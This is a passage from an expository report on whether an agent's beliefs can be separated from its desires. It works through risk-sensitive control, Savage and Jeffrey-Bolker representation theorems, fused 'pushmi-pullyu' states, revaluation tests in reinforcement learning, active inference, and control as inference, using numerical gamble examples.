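where c is the cost of a step. James, Baras and Elliott (1994), in *Risk-Sensitive Control and Dynamic Games for Partially Observed Discrete-Time Nonlinear Systems*, derived a filter of this kind and noted that it reduces to the ordinary one when the running cost is zero. James concludes that estimation is not separate from control here, because the cost appears in the filter. The extra factor is the same exponential tilt as in the model of wishful thinking, but it favours bad outcomes. A negative θ makes the agent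 seek risk and tilts the belief towards good outcomes, which would put the chance of a fault at 0.015.

Whittle solved the linear-quadratic case, in which the estimate also depends on costs that have not yet occurred. *iRiSC* (Hammoud, Jordana and Righetti, 2021) explains his method and extends it to nonlinear systems. Whittle gave each possible current state a "past stress" and a "future stress". The past stress combines the costs so far with a term for how improbable the noise would have to be, and the future stress is the cost still to come. A risk-averse agent acts as if it were in the state with the highest total.

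In the example of the push, suppose that x̂ is 2, the variance is 0.5, and R, S and θ are all 1. The future cost from position x is x²/4, and the penalty for improbability is (x − 2)². The difference x²/4 − (x − 2)² is largest at x = 2.67, so the agent uses that as its estimate and pushes by 1.33 instead of 1. If S, the weight on missing the target, falls to 0.5, the future cost becomes x²/6 and the estimate drops to 2.4, even though the measurements and the Kalman estimate of 2 have not changed. If θ is too large, pessimism outweighs the evidence, a condition known as neurotic breakdown.

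Whether this refutes the ideal depends on which quantity we call the belief. Bäuerle and Rieder (2015), in *Partially Observable Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, track the joint probability of the hidden state and the cost so far. For the machine, this is 0.1 for a fault with 2 units of damage and 0.9 for no fault and no damage. They update it by ordinary conditioning and bring in the exponential only when choosing an action. They derive the modified filter from this accurate distribution as a simplification for exponential costs. They also show that the ordinary filter is enough if the agent always knows the cost of each step.

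The ideal still applies, but one of its conditions fails because the objective is no longer a sum over steps. The belief state has to cover the cost so far as well as the state of the machine. The goal therefore affects what the agent keeps track of, as in selective modelling, but doesn't make the agent overestimate the chance of a fault. The figure of 0.45 is partly a belief and partly a step in choosing an action. Control theorists still call such a controller separated, since it acts only through its information state, but they use the word more loosely than this report does. According to its abstract, *The risk-sensitive certainty equivalence principle* (1986) discusses what separation should mean here.

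### When the model is wrong

Deliberately pessimistic forecasts can also protect an agent that doubts its own model. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* describes a decision maker who forecasts with a distribution tilted toward outcomes that are bad for him, so that his plan still works if the model is somewhat wrong. This is mathematically equivalent to having risk-sensitive preferences. The approach keeps beliefs and desires separate if the agent also keeps its untilted estimate and uses the pessimistic one only for choosing.

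Misspecification causes more trouble when the agent does not know about it. Suppose an agent must decide, for each of two machines, whether to play it or take a safe payment of 1. The first machine pays 4 and wins 10% of the time, so it is worth 0.4 per play. The second pays 5 and wins 30% of the time, so it is worth 1.5. The agent's model wrongly assumes that both have the same chance of winning. If three quarters of its data come from the first machine, the best-fitting shared estimate is 0.15, which makes both machines look worse than the safe payment, so the agent does not play the second. An estimate of 0.22 fits the data worse but leads to the right choice on both machines, because it values the first at 0.88 per play and the second at 1.10.

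Training on reward would therefore favour the less accurate estimate, and the most useful error would depend on the prizes. Separate estimates of 0.1 and 0.3 would fix the problem whatever the prizes, so the failed condition is the one requiring that the model can represent the truth. But this is little help to an agent that can't enlarge its model, and such an agent gets less reward if it computes its beliefs without regard to its goal.

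### When computation is limited

The objection to this ideal is that real agents have limited memory and computing time, so their inference is goal-driven from the start. An exact belief state over thirty yes-or-no facts needs a probability for each of more than a billion combinations. An agent has to leave most of these out, and it would be wasteful to choose what to keep without considering its goals.

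Suppose an agent can store only one bit, a yes or no, about the chance of winning the gamble. The most useful bit records whether the chance is above 0.25, since that is where the best action changes. If the prize later rises to 40, the threshold moves to 0.025, and the agent can't determine the best action from a stored "no". The bit is still accurate, but unlike the full belief state, it isn't enough to choose the best action for every reward.

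Saving memory can also mix beliefs with goals. The tilted estimate of 0.45 takes less memory than the joint distribution of faults and past damage, and it is enough for that one objective. It can't be reused for another, because 0.45 could also come from a machine with a 45% chance of a fault and no past damage. Training on a single reward creates no pressure for a network to store the joint distribution.

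Limited time has a similar effect, but here the agent's estimates can stay accurate. Imagine an agent that decides by simulating five plays of the gamble with a prize of 40. The risky action is worth 4, but 59% of the time all five simulated plays will be losses and the agent will play safe. It does better to simulate wins half the time and then give each win a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each loss a weight of 1.8. All five plays are then losses only 3% of the time, and the agent's estimate of the payoff is still correct on average. The agent would be wishful only if it left out the weights, though someone who saw only the simulations might think it was wishful anyway, because it imagines winning far more often than it would actually win.

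So part of the ideal fails under limited computation, because an agent can't compute a single belief state once and use it for any goal. What the agent models, and how carefully, should depend on what it wants. It can often still avoid bias in the predictions it does make, as with the weighted simulations. But the theorems above assume exact calculation, so they don't guarantee that avoiding bias is always the best use of limited computation.

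## Whether choices alone can tell beliefs from desires

The same choices usually fit many pairs of belief and desire. Savage's theorem attaches a single probability function to any preferences that satisfy its axioms, but only by assuming that an outcome has the same utility in every state. The resulting probabilities can differ from the agent's beliefs. The choices of the wishful agent in Caplin and Leahy's model yield a belief of 0.1, although the model gives it a belief of 0.86.

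### When value depends on the state

A homeowner will pay up to 2 for insurance that pays 100 after a fire. She may put the chance of a fire at 2% and value money the same whether or not her house burns down. Or she may put the chance at 1% and value money about twice as much after a fire, when she needs it more. Her decision fits both descriptions. In the second, she has a state-dependent utility, meaning that the value of a payoff depends on the state in which she receives it.

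We can redescribe any agent in this way. Choose a positive factor k(s) for each state, multiply the state's probability by it and divide the state's utilities by it:

P′(s) = k(s) P(s) / K and U′(a, s) = U(a, s) / k(s), where K = Σ k(s) P(s).

K makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The factor k(s) cancels in each term of the expected utility, so EU′(a) = EU(a) / K. Since K is positive and the same for every action, the ranking of actions does not change.

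For the gamble, we can use a factor of 9 for the winning state and 1 for the losing state. The weights become 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the believed chance of winning is now 0.5. Payoffs in the winning state fall to a ninth of their value. The risky action is worth 0.5 × 4/9 = 0.22, and the safe one 0.5 × 1/9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.56. The safe action is still worth 2.5 times as much as the risky one, the same ratio as when they were worth 1 and 0.4.

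Rewarding the agent for an accurate forecast, using the squared-error reward that exposes misreporting, would not separate its beliefs from its desires. The forecast is another choice, and the redescription preserves all choices. For example, an agent that believes the probability of winning is 0.5, but values rewards a ninth as much in the winning state as in the losing state, does best under that reward by stating 0.1.

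Savage's assumption excludes such cases, but in 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that the observer must still decide which consequences count as constant. Their example used two currencies whose exchange rate depends on the state. The gamble can be adapted in the same way, with gold and silver tokens. A gold token buys 1 silver token after a winning draw and 9 after a losing draw. The agent puts the chance of winning at 0.1 and values gold the same in both states. A silver token received only after a win is then worth 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 gold tokens to the agent, and one received only after a loss is worth 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. An observer who assumes that silver has a constant value sees that the agent is indifferent between these two bets and concludes that it thinks a win is as likely as a loss. The observer can treat either token as constant without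 violating Savage's axioms, and both assumptions fit everything the agent does.

*On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, by the economists Karni and Schmeidler, develops a version of Savage's theory for event-dependent preferences. The subjective probabilities in this version are not unique, and the paper gives an economic reason for selecting one of them.

### The Jeffrey-Bolker transformations

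The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory of preference that the mathematician Ethan Bolker axiomatized in the 1960s. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) sets it out for economists. The agent ranks propositions, such as "I have a refreshing swim with friends", and the theory doesn't use Savage's division into acts, states and consequences. Each proposition A has a probability P(A) and a utility U(A), which is the average utility of the ways A could be true, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. The swim might bring on cramp, so its utility depends on the agent's beliefs about cramp.

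The theory also uses the product v(A) = P(A) × U(A). If A and B cannot both be true, both P and v for "A or B" are simple sums, and the utility is v divided by P. Bolker proved that two pairs (P, v) and (P′, v′) represent the same preferences exactly when

v′ = a v + b P and P′ = c v + d P

for some numbers a, b, c and d that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the ranking the right way up;
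- c v(T) + d = 1, where T is the proposition that is true whatever happens, so that the new probabilities add up to 1;
- c v(A) + d P(A) > 0 for every proposition A, so that no probability becomes zero or negative.

The new utility is U′ = (aU + b) / (cU + d). Its derivative with respect to U is (ad − bc) / (cU + d)², which is positive, so the ranking of propositions by desirability stays the same. If c is 0, the transformation changes only the zero point and unit of utility. Otherwise it also changes the beliefs, multiplying the probability of each proposition A by cU(A) + d, which depends on how desirable A is.

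To apply this to the gamble, we need probabilities for the agent's own actions, since "I play risky" is also a proposition. If each action has probability 0.5, then v(T) = 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.7. Setting a = 1, b = 0, c = 1 and d = 0.3 meets the conditions. The multiplier is 4.3 for a gamble that wins, 0.3 for one that loses and 1.3 for playing safe. Given that the agent gambles, the weights are 0.1 × 4.3 = 0.43 for a win and 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 for a loss, so the believed chance of winning is 0.43 / 0.70 = 0.61. Given that it plays safe, both draws have the same multiplier, so the believed chance of a winning draw stays at 0.1.

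| Description of the same agent | Chance of a winning draw if it gambles | Chance of a winning draw if it plays safe | Value of the risky action | Value of the safe action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| State-dependent utility, factor 9 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Jeffrey-Bolker, c = 1 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

The last row resembles Caplin and Leahy's wishful agent, whose beliefs also depend on the action it chooses. Other values of c, with d adjusted to match, can make the believed chance that a gamble wins any number strictly between 0 and 1. A negative c makes the agent look pessimistic.

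Abram Demski's *Probability is real and value is complex* presents the transformations geometrically. It draws each event as an arrow, with probability on the horizontal axis and probability times utility on the vertical. Combining two events that cannot both happen means adding their arrows, and changing from one description of the agent to another means redrawing the axes, for instance by rotating them. Demski credits this picture to Scott Garrabrant, who based it on an observation by Vladimir Nesov. Nesov's post *Bayesian utility* writes expected utility as the ratio of two probability measures, and Bayesian updating works the same way on both.

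In Demski's example, a traveller can go left or right and is in one of two equally likely worlds, without knowing which. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village, worth 0.5, and the left path to a swamp, worth −0.5. The traveller should go left, which is worth 0.25 on average, against −0.25 for going right. After a rotation of 30 degrees, going left is still better, but the traveller now believes that the chance of being in Left World is about 0.25 if they go left and about 0.69 if they go right. One reader asked how a choice of path could be correlated with a hidden fact. Demski agrees that this is weird, but replies that it follows from the axioms, and that axioms like Savage's, which rule it out, are "cheating".

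The essay *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* (2025) explains why someone might say so. Savage's agent has to rank every function from states to consequences, including an act that brings about a nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't. It also has no beliefs about its own choices. Jeffrey's agent ranks only what it considers possible. Broome explains that, because of this restriction, the agent's preferences also don't determine a unique set of probabilities. Savage can determine one because he uses more preferences, but many of those involve gambles that nobody could set up, such as one in which a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather.

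The Jeffrey-Bolker theory does fix the probabilities in one case, when utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because cU + d can then stay positive everywhere only if c is 0. This helps little with an agent whose possible rewards are bounded, and Broome notes that nobody has given an intuitive account of what makes preferences unbounded in this sense.

### Irrational agents and the appeal to simplicity

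The redescriptions so far all treat the agent as maximising expected utility. If it may also reason badly, even more descriptions fit its choices. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann split an agent into a reward function and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes any mistakes and biases, so an agent's wishful thinking would be part of it.

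Many combinations of desires, beliefs and planning fit any given policy. A player who always takes the risky action in the gamble may want money and overestimate their chance of winning it, or may enjoy gambling and pursue that enjoyment perfectly. They may also have no preferences and a planner that outputs "play risky" whatever the reward, or they may want to play safe and have a planner that always picks the worst available action.

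When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running a planner on its reward function gives the policy, so no planner and reward together can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. The pair with no preferences is about as short as a pair can be, because it needs only that program, a reward of zero and an instruction to ignore the reward. A perfect maximiser with a reward of 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 for anything else is about as short.

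Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Whatever the true planner and reward are, we can reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The new pair produces the same policy and is only a few instructions longer.

The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent in more situations would not help. It doesn't show that the true split is complicated, but the two researchers argue informally that it is for humans. They reason that a true account of a person must also record which of their actions are mistakes, and behaviour alone doesn't settle this. They conclude that an observer needs further assumptions about what the agent values or how it reasons.

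### Whether the split is a convention

One response to these results is that there is no fact of the matter about which part of an agent's behaviour comes from belief and which from desire. On this view, "the agent thinks a win is unlikely" and "the agent thinks a win is quite likely but cares less about payoffs when it wins" are equivalent descriptions, like the same distance in miles and kilometres. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) defend a related position about goals in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. They hold that calling a system goal-directed only indicates how well a formal model fits it. One of their examples is a mouse that falls into a black hole whichever way it moves. Moving at random is then indistinguishable from perfectly pursuing the black hole, and whether the mouse counts as having that goal depends on how we set up the model.

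To conclude that nothing can tell beliefs from desires because choices cannot, one must also assume that beliefs and desires are only patterns of choice. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) reject that assumption and argue that theorems like Savage's cannot characterise degrees of belief. *Realism and representations in decision theory* compares several theories that determine the same preferences, and argues that not all of them are psychologically equivalent. For example, one program can store 0.1 as the chance of winning, and another can store 0.5 and divide payoffs in the winning state by 9. The two programs will always make the same choices, but an engineer who reads the code can tell them apart.

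If there is a fact about what an agent believes and desires, an observer needs more than unexplained choices to find it. Savage's assumption about utility is often reasonable, as when the training process computes a numerical reward by the same rule in every state. But no choice could show that the assumption is false for a particular agent, because the factors k(s) leave all choices unchanged. The token example also shows that the assumption can lead to two different beliefs.

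Another approach is to watch the agent under many different goals. Suppose an observer assumes that a prize of x is worth x to the agent in either state. The observer raises the prize for a winning draw until the agent gives up the safe payment of 1, then does the same with a prize for a losing draw. An agent with accurate beliefs switches at prizes of 10 and 1.11, which implies chances of 0.1 and 0.9. Caplin and Leahy's agent with a cost weight of 1 switches at 2.90 and 1.07. The implied chances of 0.34 and 0.94 add up to more than 1, so no single set of odds fits its choices.

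This is evidence against the simplest description of the agent, but the same switching points also fit an agent with accurate beliefs and an exponential taste for risk. The inference also assumes that the agent has the goals it was given, because the agent that assigns probability 0.5 and discounts payoffs in the winning state also switches at 10 and 1.11. Theorems that recover transition probabilities from a goal-conditioned policy likewise assume that the goal behind each choice is known. That assumption is safer for an agent that receives its goal as an input than for a person, although training doesn't guarantee that the network pursues the goal it receives.

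Another reply is that beliefs, unlike desires, should be accurate. Philosophers make this standard precise with epistemic utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Probabilism* defines as a function that scores an epistemic state, such as a set of probabilities, against the state of the world. If the score is a penalty equal to the squared error, the three descriptions in the table have average penalties of 0.09, 0.25 and 0.35 for their forecasts of the gamble, so the original description does best.

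An observer could always choose the description that makes an agent's beliefs most accurate, but would then never find a wishful agent, because some description always gives the agent accurate beliefs and odd desires. Accuracy is more useful for identifying which part of an agent holds its beliefs. If an agent has a separate predictor, training corrects that predictor by comparing its forecasts with what happened, so the predictor holds the beliefs even if the agent's choices also fit other descriptions. A network trained only on reward has no component trained this way.

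Comparisons of likelihood would also settle the matter in Jeffrey's theory. Two probability functions on an infinite domain are identical if they order all propositions in the same way (Villegas 1964, cited in Steele and Stefánsson 2020, *Notes to Decision Theory*). Any two different Jeffrey-Bolker descriptions must therefore disagree about which of some two propositions is more likely. In the gamble, the original description makes losing more likely than winning, and the transformed description reverses this. Joyce (1999) proves a theorem that starts from both probability and preference instead of deriving one from the other. To use it, an observer has to learn the agent's judgements of likelihood from something other than its choices.

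With a trained network, that source could be its internal activity. An observer can look for a quantity that changes with the evidence about the draw but not with the prize, then alter it and see whether the choices change as they would under different odds. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that looking inside seems to avoid some of the problems with behaviour, but they point out that a probe also depends on an interpretation of what the internal states mean. The method also requires the network to represent the odds separately. If it has learned only a value of 0.4 for the risky action, its internal activity is as ambiguous as its choices.

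## Single states that carry both a belief and a desire

A fused state combines a description of the world and a valuation that can't be separated. For example, an agent might store a value of 0.4 for a risky action, with no separate estimate of the odds. At first sight, this agent can't be wishful about the odds, because it has no belief about them for its desires to distort.

### Signals that describe and direct

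When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come running. In *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995), the philosopher Ruth Millikan argues that the call has both descriptive and directive content. It is descriptive because it works as it should only if there is food where the hen is calling, and directive because its function is to bring the chicks there. In terms of direction of fit, the call has to match the world and the chicks have to act to match the call. Millikan named such signals pushmi-pullyu representations after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

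A fused signal is simpler than a belief plus a desire. To use the plain belief that there is food nearby, a chick would also need a desire to eat and a way to combine the two into a decision. The call leads to action without these steps. Millikan therefore expects that beliefs and desires evolved later, out of fused states, and that people still have some fused states. For example, an intention to travel tomorrow guides what you do and also serves as a forecast you can plan around, so you don't waste space storing the same information twice.

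Some philosophers doubt that this category is useful. Millikan's account is a form of teleosemantics, which explains a representation's meaning by its function. Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that the core claims of teleosemantics imply that if simple representations are fused, all representations are fused. That would undermine one of the main reasons for introducing the category.

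We can avoid this dispute by asking what an agent can do with a state. Kim Sterelny takes this approach in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), which Spurrett (2015) discusses in *The Natural History of Desire*. Sterelny starts with the detection system, which links one cue to one response. A cockroach runs when hairs on its head register a gust of air, whether the gust comes from a toad or a magazine. Some animals combine several cues. A reed warbler decides whether to reject an egg based on its size, colour and shape, and any recent sighting of a cuckoo. Some animals can also respond to the same thing in several ways. Sterelny calls a state decoupled if it tracks some aspect of the world without having the function of controlling any particular behaviour.

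A range of responses may not be enough to show that a state is decoupled. A vervet monkey that hides from one eagle but only watches another could have one state for near eagles and another for distant ones, each with its own fixed response. Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, therefore proposes that a state is decoupled if it leads to different actions under different motivations. An animal that climbs a tree for fruit when hungry, but rests in its shade when hot, may be using one representation of the tree for two goals. Frogs seem to work differently. They use one kind of visual information to catch prey and another to avoid obstacles, and brain damage can remove one ability without the other.

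### Action values

A model-free agent can learn the value Q of the risky action by adjusting it after every play:

Q ← Q + α (r − Q)

Here r is the reward it has just received and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.1 and Q is 0.4, a win moves Q to 0.76 and a loss moves it to 0.36. One play in ten wins, so the average of the new values is 0.1 × 0.76 + 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.4, and Q stays around 0.4.

Suppose a second machine pays 1 with probability 0.4. A win moves Q from 0.4 to 0.46 and a loss moves it to 0.36, so the average is again 0.4. The agent stores the same number for both machines, although the second wins four times as often. If both machines start paying 5, the first is worth 0.5 and the second 2, so the agent should play safe on the first and gamble on the second. It can't work this out from the stored 0.4.

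Like the hen's call, the value is both a forecast and a guide to action. Its contents are harder to separate, though. We can state each of the call's two contents on its own, but we can't recover the odds or the prize from 0.4 alone.

### Changing only the reward

Papineau's criterion leads to a revaluation test, in which an experimenter changes how much an outcome is worth and watches whether behaviour adapts without relearning. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food when a bell rings, and we then feed it until it is full. The rat will still press if it has only associated the bell with pressing, but it will stop if it has learned that pressing brings food.

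Suppose the prize in the gamble has been 40, so the agent values the risky action at 4, and the agent then gets notice that the prize has fallen to 4. An agent that stores the odds separately switches to the safe action immediately, but one that stores only the value can't use the notice. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate takes 18 more plays on average to fall below 1.

Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020), in *The LoCA Regret*, adapted tests of this kind from neuroscience for reinforcement learning. Their environment has an exit at each end. At first one exit gives a reward of 4 and the other 2, so the agent learns to head for the first from almost everywhere. The reward at the first exit then drops to 1. The agent trains on the new reward only in a small zone around that exit, and it can't leave the zone without ending the episode. When it returns to the full environment, the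 best direction has changed almost everywhere, including in places it has not visited since the reward dropped.

They measured how much extra training each agent needed before it reliably reached the better exit. In a small grid world, an agent that learned a world model and planned fully with it needed none, even if it had learned the model ten times more slowly than usual. Regret, the sum of the agent's failures over the extra training steps, was about 14,900 for Sarsa and 39,500 for Q-learning, which are both model-free methods that store action values.

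An agent with a world model can still fail to adapt when its task changes. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) compared three simple model-based agents that learned the original task about equally well. The only one that adapted predicted one step ahead and kept updating its value estimates for randomly chosen places across the whole grid. Another agent with the same kind of model failed because it updated only the value of its current position.

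The remaining agent predicted two steps ahead. Its state after two steps depends on its second action, which was not an input to the model, so the model's predictions reflected the habits the agent had formed when the first exit gave the highest reward. Both agents that failed did worse than Sarsa. They mostly moved back and forth and received no reward, while Sarsa kept heading for the first exit and received a reward of 1.

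Wan and colleagues also tested two deep-learning agents, PlaNet and DreamerV2, on a simulated robot arm. Both agents, which learn world models from images, adapted poorly. Van Seijen and colleagues had found a similar weakness in MuZero, which also plans with a learned model. These systems date from 2019 and 2020, so the results may not hold for newer ones. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) proposes harder versions of the test with random rewards, one of which also has changing dynamics.

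Failing the test does not prove that an agent's states are fused. The agent that updated only its current location kept transitions and rewards apart but planned badly. An agent may also fail because it has not noticed the change. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) points out that the agent receives no explicit signal of the change.

Passing the test does not prove that an agent's beliefs are unbiased. If the prize is cut from 4 to 1 for Caplin and Leahy's wishful agent with a cost weight of 1, the value it gives the risky action falls at once from 1.85 to 0.16, and it switches to the safe action. But if it gambled, it would still overestimate its chance of winning, at 0.23.

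### Storing expected future states

An agent can also store something between an action value and a full world model. The successor representation records how often the agent expects to visit each state in future, counting later visits for less, and keeps the rewards in a separate list:

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′)

M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state s′ when the agent starts in s and follows its current policy. R(s′) is the reward for being in s′. For the risky action, M is 0.1 for the winning state and 0.9 for the losing state. If the prize rises to 40, the agent multiplies M by R again and gets 4 without relearning anything.

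M depends on the policy, so it also depends indirectly on the goal that shaped the policy. Suppose an agent can take a reward of 1 outside a room or go through the door to find two boxes. The red box gives 4 and the blue one gives 2, and the agent may open only one. After the agent has learned to open the red box every time, it sees a notice that the red box now gives 0.5.

| What the agent has stored | Value it gives the door after the notice | What it does | Reward |
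|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 4 | goes in and opens red | 0.5 |
| Successor representation, not yet relearned | 0.5 | takes the payment outside | 1 |
| World model, with full planning | 2 | goes in and opens blue | 2 |

As in the two-step model, the successor representation gives the wrong answer because it still predicts that the agent will open the red box. This prediction accurately describes what the agent used to do, so it isn't wishful. The goal affected the prediction only through the agent's own actions.

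### Minds made of predictions alone

Some neuroscientists and philosophers propose that desires are not a separate kind of state. In their theory, active inference, the brain has only predictions, and a goal is a prediction held so firmly that the brain acts to make it true. *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain* (Yon, Heyes and Press, 2020) criticises the theory but explains how it works. According to the theory, the brain compares its predictions with sensory input. It can remove a mismatch by revising the prediction, which is perception, or by moving the body until the prediction comes true, which is action. A hungry rat would press a lever because it expects not to be hungry later, and therefore expects to press the lever.

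Whether the brain revises or acts depends on precision, the weight it gives to the prediction relative to the sensory evidence. Suppose your hand is by your side and you want a mug 30 cm away. The prediction places your hand at 30 cm, and the sensory evidence places it at 0. With equal weights, the brain's estimate is 15 cm. If the prediction has nine times the weight of the evidence, the estimate is 27 cm, and the mismatch with the evidence makes the arm move.

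Yon and colleagues object that one state can't represent both where the hand is and where you want it to be. To get the arm moving, the brain has to give more weight to its prediction and so less to the evidence that the hand is still by your side. In the example, the brain's estimate of the hand's position is wrong by 27 centimetres. Yet people can watch a reach and correct it when something disturbs it, which requires an accurate estimate of the hand's position as well as a goal. Drug addiction is also hard to explain with one kind of state, since people can expect a drug to be unrewarding and still feel compelled to take it. Yon and colleagues accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, but deny that this holds at every level.

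One reply is that active inference already has separate terms for the two when an agent plans. The formula that Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020) give in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* has the agent choose the plan with the lowest expected free energy. For a single action a, this is

G(a) = − Σ q(o | a) ln p̃(o) − I(a)

Here q(o | a) is the agent's forecast of what it will observe after action a, and p̃(o) is a "prior" that gives high probability to observations the agent prefers. I(a) is how much the agent expects to learn about the hidden state of the world.

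For the gamble, let p̃ be proportional to e raised to the power of the reward. This gives probabilities of about 0.94 for receiving 4, 0.05 for receiving 1 and 0.02 for receiving nothing. The first term of G is 3.67 for the risky action and 3.07 for the safe one, and the gap of 0.6 exactly equals the difference between their expected rewards. If gambling reveals the draw and playing safe doesn't, the information term lowers the risky action's score by 0.33 to 3.34, which is still above 3.07, so the agent still plays safe. Its forecast of a win is 0.1 throughout, so the 0.94 works as a desire even though it has the form of a probability.

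The formula answers the objection that active inference has no room for both beliefs and desires, but using it means accepting much of that objection, because the agent now has two distributions with different roles. Yon and colleagues expected this kind of reply. They say that versions of the theory with separate predictions about the world and about possible actions could restore the distinction. They would welcome this, but think it would mean giving up part of the ambition to explain everything by reducing prediction error.

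Millidge and colleagues also note that active inference still risks bias, because preferences are part of the agent's model of the world, which tends to predict that the preferences will be fulfilled. The paper contrasts this with control as inference, a related machine learning method that represents success with an additional variable and leaves the world model unbiased. That method can also become optimistic if the agent lets the assumption of success change its beliefs about how the world responds.

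### States and models built around a goal

Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, propose that an agent's description of the world and its valuation arise together from its goal. They define an experience as a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences. Distributions that rank equally form one "telic" state, from the Greek word for an end or purpose. If you only want to reach the park, every route there belongs to the same state. If you also want coffee on the way, the routes that pass your café form one state and the others form another.

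If the goal in the gamble is a high average reward, a machine that pays 4 with probability 0.1 and one that pays 1 with probability 0.4 belong to the same telic state. The action value of 0.4 is ambiguous in the same way.

Only part of the theory depends on the goal. To work out which experiences a policy will produce, the agent multiplies the policy's action probabilities by the environment's observation probabilities, which don't depend on the goal. Amir and colleagues assume that the agent has a fixed model of its environment. The agent also estimates its current telic state by finding the distribution most likely to have produced its history so far, without favouring distributions it prefers. The goal determines which differences the agent ignores, as in selective modelling, but does not make good outcomes look more likely.

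The AI researcher Richard Ngo keeps beliefs and goals separate but gives them the same form. In his essay *On Goal-Models*, a goal-model is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be, so one can talk about the distance between a belief and a goal. Ngo admits that the idea is still undeveloped. He contrasts goal-models with utility functions, which can score any state of the world but usually depend on simple features. An architect may have a detailed idea of the perfect cathedral without knowing how to weigh a chance of one cathedral against a chance of another.

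An agent with a goal-model can look wishful when it isn't. If its goal-model is "holding the prize of 4", it will gamble even if its world model puts the chance of winning at 0.1, because the safe action never gets it the prize. However, Ngo describes one way goals might bias beliefs, suggesting that people protect their ideas of who they are partly by looking away from evidence that might disprove them.

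### When a fused state is wishful

Combining a belief and a desire in one state does not by itself make an agent wishful. An accurate action value of 0.4 for a prize worth 4 does not rest on an inflated probability. If the prize falls to 2, the value falls to 0.2 once the agent has relearned it, as it should given the odds.

A fused signal can be false most of the time without any wishful thinking. Suppose walking to the hen lowers a chick's utility by 0.1 and getting food raises it by 1. The chick should come whenever the chance of food is above 0.1, so a hen that called whenever the chance passed that threshold could be wrong almost nine times in ten. The call would be correct as an instruction, even though it would look very optimistic as a description. The same reasoning can favour false alarms about bad outcomes. Millikan notes that the eyeblink reflex may fire uselessly many times for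 each time it protects the eye.

Wishful thinking can start when another part of the agent uses a state that combines a belief and a desire as if it were only a belief. Suppose a network values one slot machine at 0.4, because it pays 4 with probability 0.1, and another at 0.3, because it pays 0.5 with probability 0.6. If a later layer uses these values to forecast which machine is more likely to pay out, it will pick the first, although the second pays out six times as often. If the first machine's prize doubles, its value rises to 0.8 and the layer will forecast a payout as even more likely, although the odds have not changed. The forecast is wishful because it rises with the prize, even though the values it uses are accurate.

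The estimate of 27 centimetres for the hand's position is also wishful while it lasts, because the brain would put the hand nearer its true position if it didn't want the mug. The prediction that the hand will soon be at the mug is different, because the agent can make it true. *An informal definition of goals for embedded agents* defines an agent's goals as events that are likely according to its model of itself, but only if it acts to make them happen. Such a prediction is accurate as long as the agent properly accounts for what it can't control, such as whether the walls in Sokoban leave room for a box.

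## Predictions conditioned on success

Suppose you hear that a stranger came home from a casino with a fortune. You can correctly infer that the stranger gambled and was lucky. But if you plan your own evening by asking what people who come home with fortunes have done, you will copy the gambling and count on the luck. Some machine-learning methods choose actions in roughly this way, by treating success as a fact the agent has observed and inferring what led to it.

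### Success as an observation

*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) explains that control as inference, unlike active inference, keeps the agent's model of the world accurate and adds the goal by conditioning on success. Choosing an action becomes an inference problem, so the agent can plan with standard algorithms for probabilistic reasoning.

The method adds a yes-or-no variable O, the optimality variable, to every time step. In the version that Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, presents, the probability that a step counts as optimal is

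P(Oₜ = 1 | sₜ, aₜ) = exp(r(sₜ, aₜ)).

A probability cannot exceed 1, so no reward can be positive. If the rewards have a maximum, we can subtract it from all of them without changing the problem. In the gamble we subtract 4. A win is then optimal with probability e⁰ = 1, the safe payment with probability e⁻³ = 0.050, and a loss with probability e⁻⁴ = 0.018.

The agent now supposes that O was 1 at every step and applies Bayes' rule. For a trajectory τ, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, this gives

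P(τ | all O = 1) ∝ [ P(s₁) Π P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) ] × exp( Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) ).

The part in square brackets is the probability that the world produces this sequence of states when the agent takes these actions. The exponential gives more weight to sequences with a higher total reward. The agent's policy is the probability of each action given success.

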